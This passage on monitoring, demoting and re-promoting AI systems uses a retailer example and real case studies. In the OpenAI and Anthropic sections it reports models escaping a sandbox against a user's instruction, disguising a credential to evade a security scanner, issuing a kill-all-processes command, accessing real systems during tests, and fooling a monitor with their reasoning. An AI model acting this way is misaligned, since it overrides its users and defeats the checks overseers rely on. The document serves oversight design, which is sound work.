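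Checking a model for changes every hour by tracking the probabilities it assigns to its output tokens would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. But only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, returned those probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the model's ordinary output. It finds prompts for which even a tiny change to the model can greatly alter the answer, then checks them repeatedly. This costs one thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only ordinary output.

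The retailer can also rerun 100 cases from its regression set every night, even when nothing seems to have changed. It should first measure how many answers differ on a normal night.

### Regressions that Anthropic's tests missed

A supplier may not know that its own product has got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that reduced the quality of its coding agent in March and April 2026:

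- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of quality, but users complained, and it reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. It fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the agent's code worse. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

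The company told users about the lower reasoning setting when it made the change. It discovered only later that the other two changes had unintended effects.

The deletion bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by the company's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic then needed more than a week to find the cause. The instruction to write less passed several weeks of internal testing with no decline on the chosen evaluations. When the company later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop for two models.

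A drop of that size is hard to detect with a small test. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 90% success rate from 87%, a tester needs about 1,800 cases for each version, though fewer may be enough if both versions attempt the same cases. A larger test would have revealed the deletion bug only if it included a session that was left idle for an hour and then continued.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs, one of which sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. The bug affected about 0.8% of requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to how the company distributed traffic. Anthropic's evaluations didn't capture the decline in quality, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

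Even if all those first misdirected requests had produced wrong answers, the overall error rate would have risen by less than one percentage point. A chart built to detect a rise from 2% to 5% would take around three months to raise an alarm. But a user's later requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so a few users had a much worse experience than the average suggests. For the retailer, several complaints from customers whose cases share a feature may be better evidence than the overall error rate.

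In both cases, users noticed the decline before Anthropic's tests detected it, but the company found the early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It has since promised to evaluate every change to the agent's instructions more broadly, release changes more gradually, and have more of its staff use the public version. After the 2025 bugs, it also promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

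Customers can also look for evidence in their own records. InfoQ (2026) reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, published an independent analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. The retailer can do this only if it records each request and the system's answer, actions and version. It should start before it promotes the system from recommending to executing, because it can't reconstruct the system's normal behaviour after the system has changed.

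## Withdrawing authority and restoring it

Suppose the CUSUM chart for late-delivery compensation raises an alarm. The system has been deciding 500 of these cases a week by itself, and its error rate seems to have risen from 2% to 5%. As with promotion, the retailer should have decided in advance how much authority to withdraw and what would justify restoring it.

### Triggers and responses

| Trigger | Example | First response |
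|---|---|---|
| Severe event | The system sends a £20,000 refund to a thief | Full stop for that kind of action |
| Crossed error threshold | Errors on late-delivery payments rise from 2% to 5% | Act with approval |
| Failed safeguard | The payment software no longer enforces the £50 cap | Recommend, with the system's payment credentials withdrawn |
| Lapsed evidence | The supplier retires the model that the retailer tested | Act with approval |
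| Changed rule | A new law raises compensation for parcels over a week late | Narrower limits, with those parcels sent to clerks |

Returning the system to recommending is enough when payments are unsafe but its judgement still seems sound. If its judgement is in doubt, its advice could mislead the clerks too, so the retailer should switch it off until someone knows more.

Approval may cost more than the errors it prevents. At £3 a review, checking 500 cases a week costs £1,500. At a 5% error rate, the system makes 25 errors in those cases. If each error costs £35 and clerks catch 60% of them, they save £525. The retailer can still justify approval for a week or two, because the error rate may be rising and clerks will check 500 cases a week instead of the 50 in the audit sample. Once the clerks find out which kinds of cases are going wrong, the retailer can send them only those.

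### Automatic demotion and separate thresholds

Software can demote a system without waiting for a person, because a needless demotion usually only takes up some clerks' time and delays customers. A mistaken promotion can send money to the wrong people for weeks before anyone notices.

Weber and Taneja use this asymmetry in their recovery rule. In their design, a fast script handles the requests it recognises and a slower reasoning model handles the rest. To withdraw authority, the software narrows the range of requests the script may take, and requests outside that range immediately return to the slower model. The trigger can be a drift alarm, a tripped guard, lasting disagreement in shadow running or a person's decision. Nobody has to authorise this reduction, but a person must authorise every promotion.

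The slower model is a dependable fallback partly because it never stops working. Before a script gets any requests, the software also checks that the fallback still runs with its own model, instructions and tools. If the check fails, the script can't be promoted. The retailer's fallback is its clerks, who are harder to keep ready than a model.

The retailer also needs separate thresholds for demotion and promotion. Suppose it audits 200 late-delivery cases a month and uses a single threshold of 2%, so that the system needs approval after a month with five or more errors and acts alone after a month with four or fewer. If the true error rate stays at exactly 2%, chance alone will change the system's level about every other month, and clerks will keep gaining and losing the same work.

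If demotion instead requires nine errors while promotion still requires four or fewer, the unchanged system will be demoted by chance only about once in four years. The monthly count becomes less sensitive, however, since at a true error rate of 5% it reaches nine in only two months out of three. The CUSUM chart can detect the problem faster. A minimum stay at the lower level, perhaps four weeks, also prevents one good week from reversing a demotion.

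### Authority that expires

Alarms work only if somebody maintains them. An expiry date protects the retailer even if nobody does, because the system loses its authority unless a named person renews it. For late-delivery payments, the retailer might grant authority for six months and require a recent audit, a current regression test and a successful drill before each renewal.

Expiry also makes inaction safer. If the person responsible leaves and nobody takes over, the system goes back to needing approval instead of running for years on old evidence. But a renewal that takes one click will soon become a formality. The retailer should start the review about six weeks before the expiry date and avoid setting that date just before Christmas, when a shortage of clerks would make it hard to refuse renewal.

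### Stopping, repairing and handing over

Suppose the alarm went off because a courier started reporting delivery times in a different time zone. Some parcels that arrived on time now look a day late, and the system pays £20 for each.

The payment software has to enforce the stop and reject queued payments that rely on the old authority. Any clerk on duty should be able to trigger the stop.

Half-finished cases need more care. The system may have promised a customer £20 but not paid it, or sent a payment and received no confirmation. The retailer should probably honour the promise, but it should check the payment provider's records before sending money again. It can list these cases before the promotion and decide whether to complete, reverse or hand over each one.

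Next, the retailer has to find the customers already affected. If the chart takes two and a half weeks to detect the problem, staff will have about 1,260 cases to re-examine, or 126 hours of work at six minutes each. Filtering by courier would reduce the work, but only after someone has found the cause. The retailer may decide not to recover the £20 overpayments, but it should pay anyone the system wrongly refused. Clerks taking over open cases need to see what the system has already promised and which customers have waited longest.

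To confirm the cause, staff can correct the time zone and rerun the affected cases. If the errors disappear, those cases belong in the regression set. The system then works under approval until new evidence justifies restoring its authority. Evidence unaffected by the fault, such as a recent test of the payment cap, still counts. As with the first promotion, a person authorises the return, and the system starts with a small share of cases.

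### Fifty hours of review a week

If all 500 cases return to approval at six minutes each, the retailer needs

500 × 6 / 60 = 50 hours of review a week.

A clerk with other duties might manage 25 hours a week, so the retailer needs two clerks. If it also wants to re-examine the 1,260 earlier cases within two weeks, it needs another 63 hours a week, for a total of 113 hours, or five clerks.

With only one clerk, 250 cases a week go unreviewed, and after four weeks 1,000 customers are waiting. She could clear the queue by spending three minutes on each case, but she would probably miss more errors. Six minutes is a practised clerk's speed, and if clerks who haven't done the work for a year take nine, the weekly total rises from 50 hours to 75.

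### How the human fallback decays

Once the system acts alone, the retailer has less reason to keep people who can do the system's work. Some clerks leave, others lose their access to the payment software, and new staff learn the policy without applying it. Those who stay may also lose skill.

The best-known recent evidence on lost skill comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021, the clinics introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. They used it on some days but not others.

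The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was an observational study, so the tool may not have caused the fall. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra workload might explain the result. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other differences could remain. Detection rates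 also fell most at the clinics where they had been highest, which may partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

Detection with the tool switched on was 25.3%, also below the earlier 28.4%, though that difference could be due to chance. Something other than lost skill may therefore have lowered detection in both groups. But if the doctors did lose skill, regular practice didn't prevent it, since they still did 47% of their examinations without AI.

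*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of this kind of deskilling only in the Polish study. Later evidence is more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used an AI tool. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they used the tool and 27.2% after it was removed. Among less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant.

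The Norwegian trial measured doctors' performance after the tool was removed, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary. Their trial could also have missed a moderate loss, since the confidence interval for experienced doctors ran from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher. Neither study covers people who stop doing a job altogether, as clerks do when a system acts alone. The retailer can't assume that its clerks will lose their skill, but it needs to test whether they have.

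### Drills and retained manual work

The 5% of cases held back for approval give clerks some practice, but only on 25 late-delivery cases a week, or two and a half hours' work in total. Five clerks sharing them would each handle five cases a week and, at a 2% error rate, see a wrong proposal about once every ten weeks. Supervisors can make up for this by adding deliberate errors to some proposals and by hiding the system's answer until the clerk has decided.

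The retailer could test the whole fallback with a drill one day each quarter, stopping the system's payments and sending the day's 100 cases to clerks, which is ten hours' work. Staff would record how long the stop took, whether any queued payments still went out, how many deliberately planted errors the clerks caught, and how many cases remained at closing time. It makes sense to announce the first drill, but later ones should come without warning. Some customers will wait longer that day, but the drill could reveal problems such as an expired login before a real failure.

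Weber and Taneja propose a further test for the system. In simulation, they would periodically make a script's goal worthless and check that the system stops pursuing it. For example, the retailer could tell a test copy that the compensation scheme has ended. If the copy keeps paying compensation, it has learned a routine that continues even when the reason for it is gone.

### Cruise's driverless permits

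On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her, braked and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. According to Cruise, outside engineers found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. Pulling over is normally cautious, but here it increased the harm, so a stop procedure needs testing in the situations where it might be used.

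The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) met Cruise the next day. California DMV (2023) says in its suspension order that the video it saw ended at the first stop, that Cruise didn't disclose the later movement, and that it received the full recording on 13 October. A law firm paid by Cruise later concluded that staff had played or tried to play the full video, and that connection problems had probably hampered some of the meetings. More than 100 employees had known about the dragging, but nobody pointed it out to officials. The firm found no proof that Cruise's staff intended to mislead them.

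On 24 October, the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing with immediate effect. It acted after a severe event and a loss of trust in what the company reported. Cruise could ask for a hearing, but the suspension would stay in force in the meantime. Cruise kept its permit to test cars with a safety driver, so it lost only its authority to run them without one. It then voluntarily paused all its driving nationwide, including in cars driven by people.

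About a month after the crash, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update (Fortune, 2024). The update addressed the car's behaviour but not the failure to disclose it. Cruise also replaced senior managers and published the law firm's report. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million federal penalty for incomplete crash reports. The settlement runs for at least two years and includes quarterly meetings with the regulator, according to Products Liability Law Reporter.

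To regain its driverless permits, Cruise had to show the California DMV that it had corrected the deficiencies. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date and didn't list the steps the department had given Cruise, so outsiders couldn't judge how close the company was to completing them. Cruise had not regained the permits when General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

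California has since given its DMV more graded responses. The agency can now limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in certain weather, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which the company reduced a model's authority. The model was designed to work alone for very long periods, and some OpenAI staff had access to it. In one test, a user told the model to post its results only to an internal channel, but the benchmark's instructions were to publish them. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then published the results. In another case, it disguised a credential to get past a security scanner.

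OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour, and the company paused internal access. It then made four changes:

- It built new tests from the incidents.
- It trained the model to remember instructions during long runs.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole series of actions and can pause the session for the user to check.
- It gave users a better view of what the model had done.

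OpenAI's evidence for the model's return came from rerunning a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited internal access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

A replay is a sensible minimum, but it mainly tests for failures the company already knows about. The severity ratings also look too lenient. One missed action was a command to kill every process on the machine that the model had permission to kill, and it did no damage only because it timed out. A retailer should count such an event as a near miss and rate it by what could have happened.

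OpenAI didn't disclose when the pause began or ended, how many incidents led to it, or what share of unwanted actions the new safeguards caught. Without that share, outsiders can't judge how reliable the safeguards are.

### Anthropic's evaluations and training environments

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but an outside partner's misconfigured environment had left the connection open. Anthropic had halted cyber evaluations that could reach the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

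Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a wider pause. The company stopped external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped internal ones too. It also paused the riskier training environments, in which models practise tasks and earn rewards, for several weeks.

During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched records of recent internal evaluations for escapes and moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation. Outside partners had to agree to check that each environment was sealed before testing, state what was out of bounds, and monitor the model as it worked. Internal and external evaluations and most training then resumed. Some high-risk environments stayed closed pending a manual review or a better classifier.

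In a later assessment, Anthropic reported a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It broadened the search from about 141,000 records to 481 million and found no others as severe. It couldn't identify a single root cause for the models' behavior, and it withdrew its earlier explanation that they had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In a simulation of the worst incident, the model involved was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models were willing to about 30% of the time.

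Anthropic resumed the evaluations because it had made the environments safer, but it had not shown that the models would behave well in them. That can be reasonable, since a sealed environment, like a £50 cap, limits the harm whatever a model tries to do. But relying on the environment for safety is also a reason not to give the same models more freedom outside it. The company reports that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour in tests, but one kind of after-the-fact monitor missed the worst incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real.

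Anthropic didn't say how many training environments it had paused, or what test results would have kept the evaluations closed. METR had agreed to investigate the incidents independently, but that work came after the return.

An earlier pause is a clearer example of restoring authority piece by piece. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those in use. Each faulty environment could return only after its owner fixed it and it passed a new review. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer.

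### Whether commercial pressure makes demotion rare

Letting the system act alone saves the retailer £1,500 a week in reviews of late-delivery claims, and a manager who has promised that saving will be slow to give it up. The stakes were far larger at Cruise. GM's chief executive had said the company could earn $50 billion a year by 2030, and Cruise lost $732 million in the quarter before the suspension, according to The Robot Report. Cruise paused its other driving only after the state withdrew its driverless permits, three weeks after the crash. Even GM's later admission of failings had a commercial purpose, as GM hoped it would help return the cars to the road (Welch, 2024, *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*).

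The other two cases weaken the charge, because OpenAI and Anthropic paused work without describing any order from a regulator. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. But the pauses mainly affected internal use, tests and training, which customers hardly notice. Withdrawing a product is harder, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* describes the complaints when Anthropic paused access to its latest models.

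Three published cases can't show how often companies should have demoted a system and didn't. A company with few demotions may have good systems or may ignore its alarms. Some reluctance to demote is justified, since paying £1,500 a week to prevent £525 of errors makes sense only for a short time. A better measure than the number of demotions is how many alarms crossed a threshold fixed in advance, how many of those led to a demotion, and how long each demotion took. The retailer should report these figures to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the savings, and give that person the power to stop the system.
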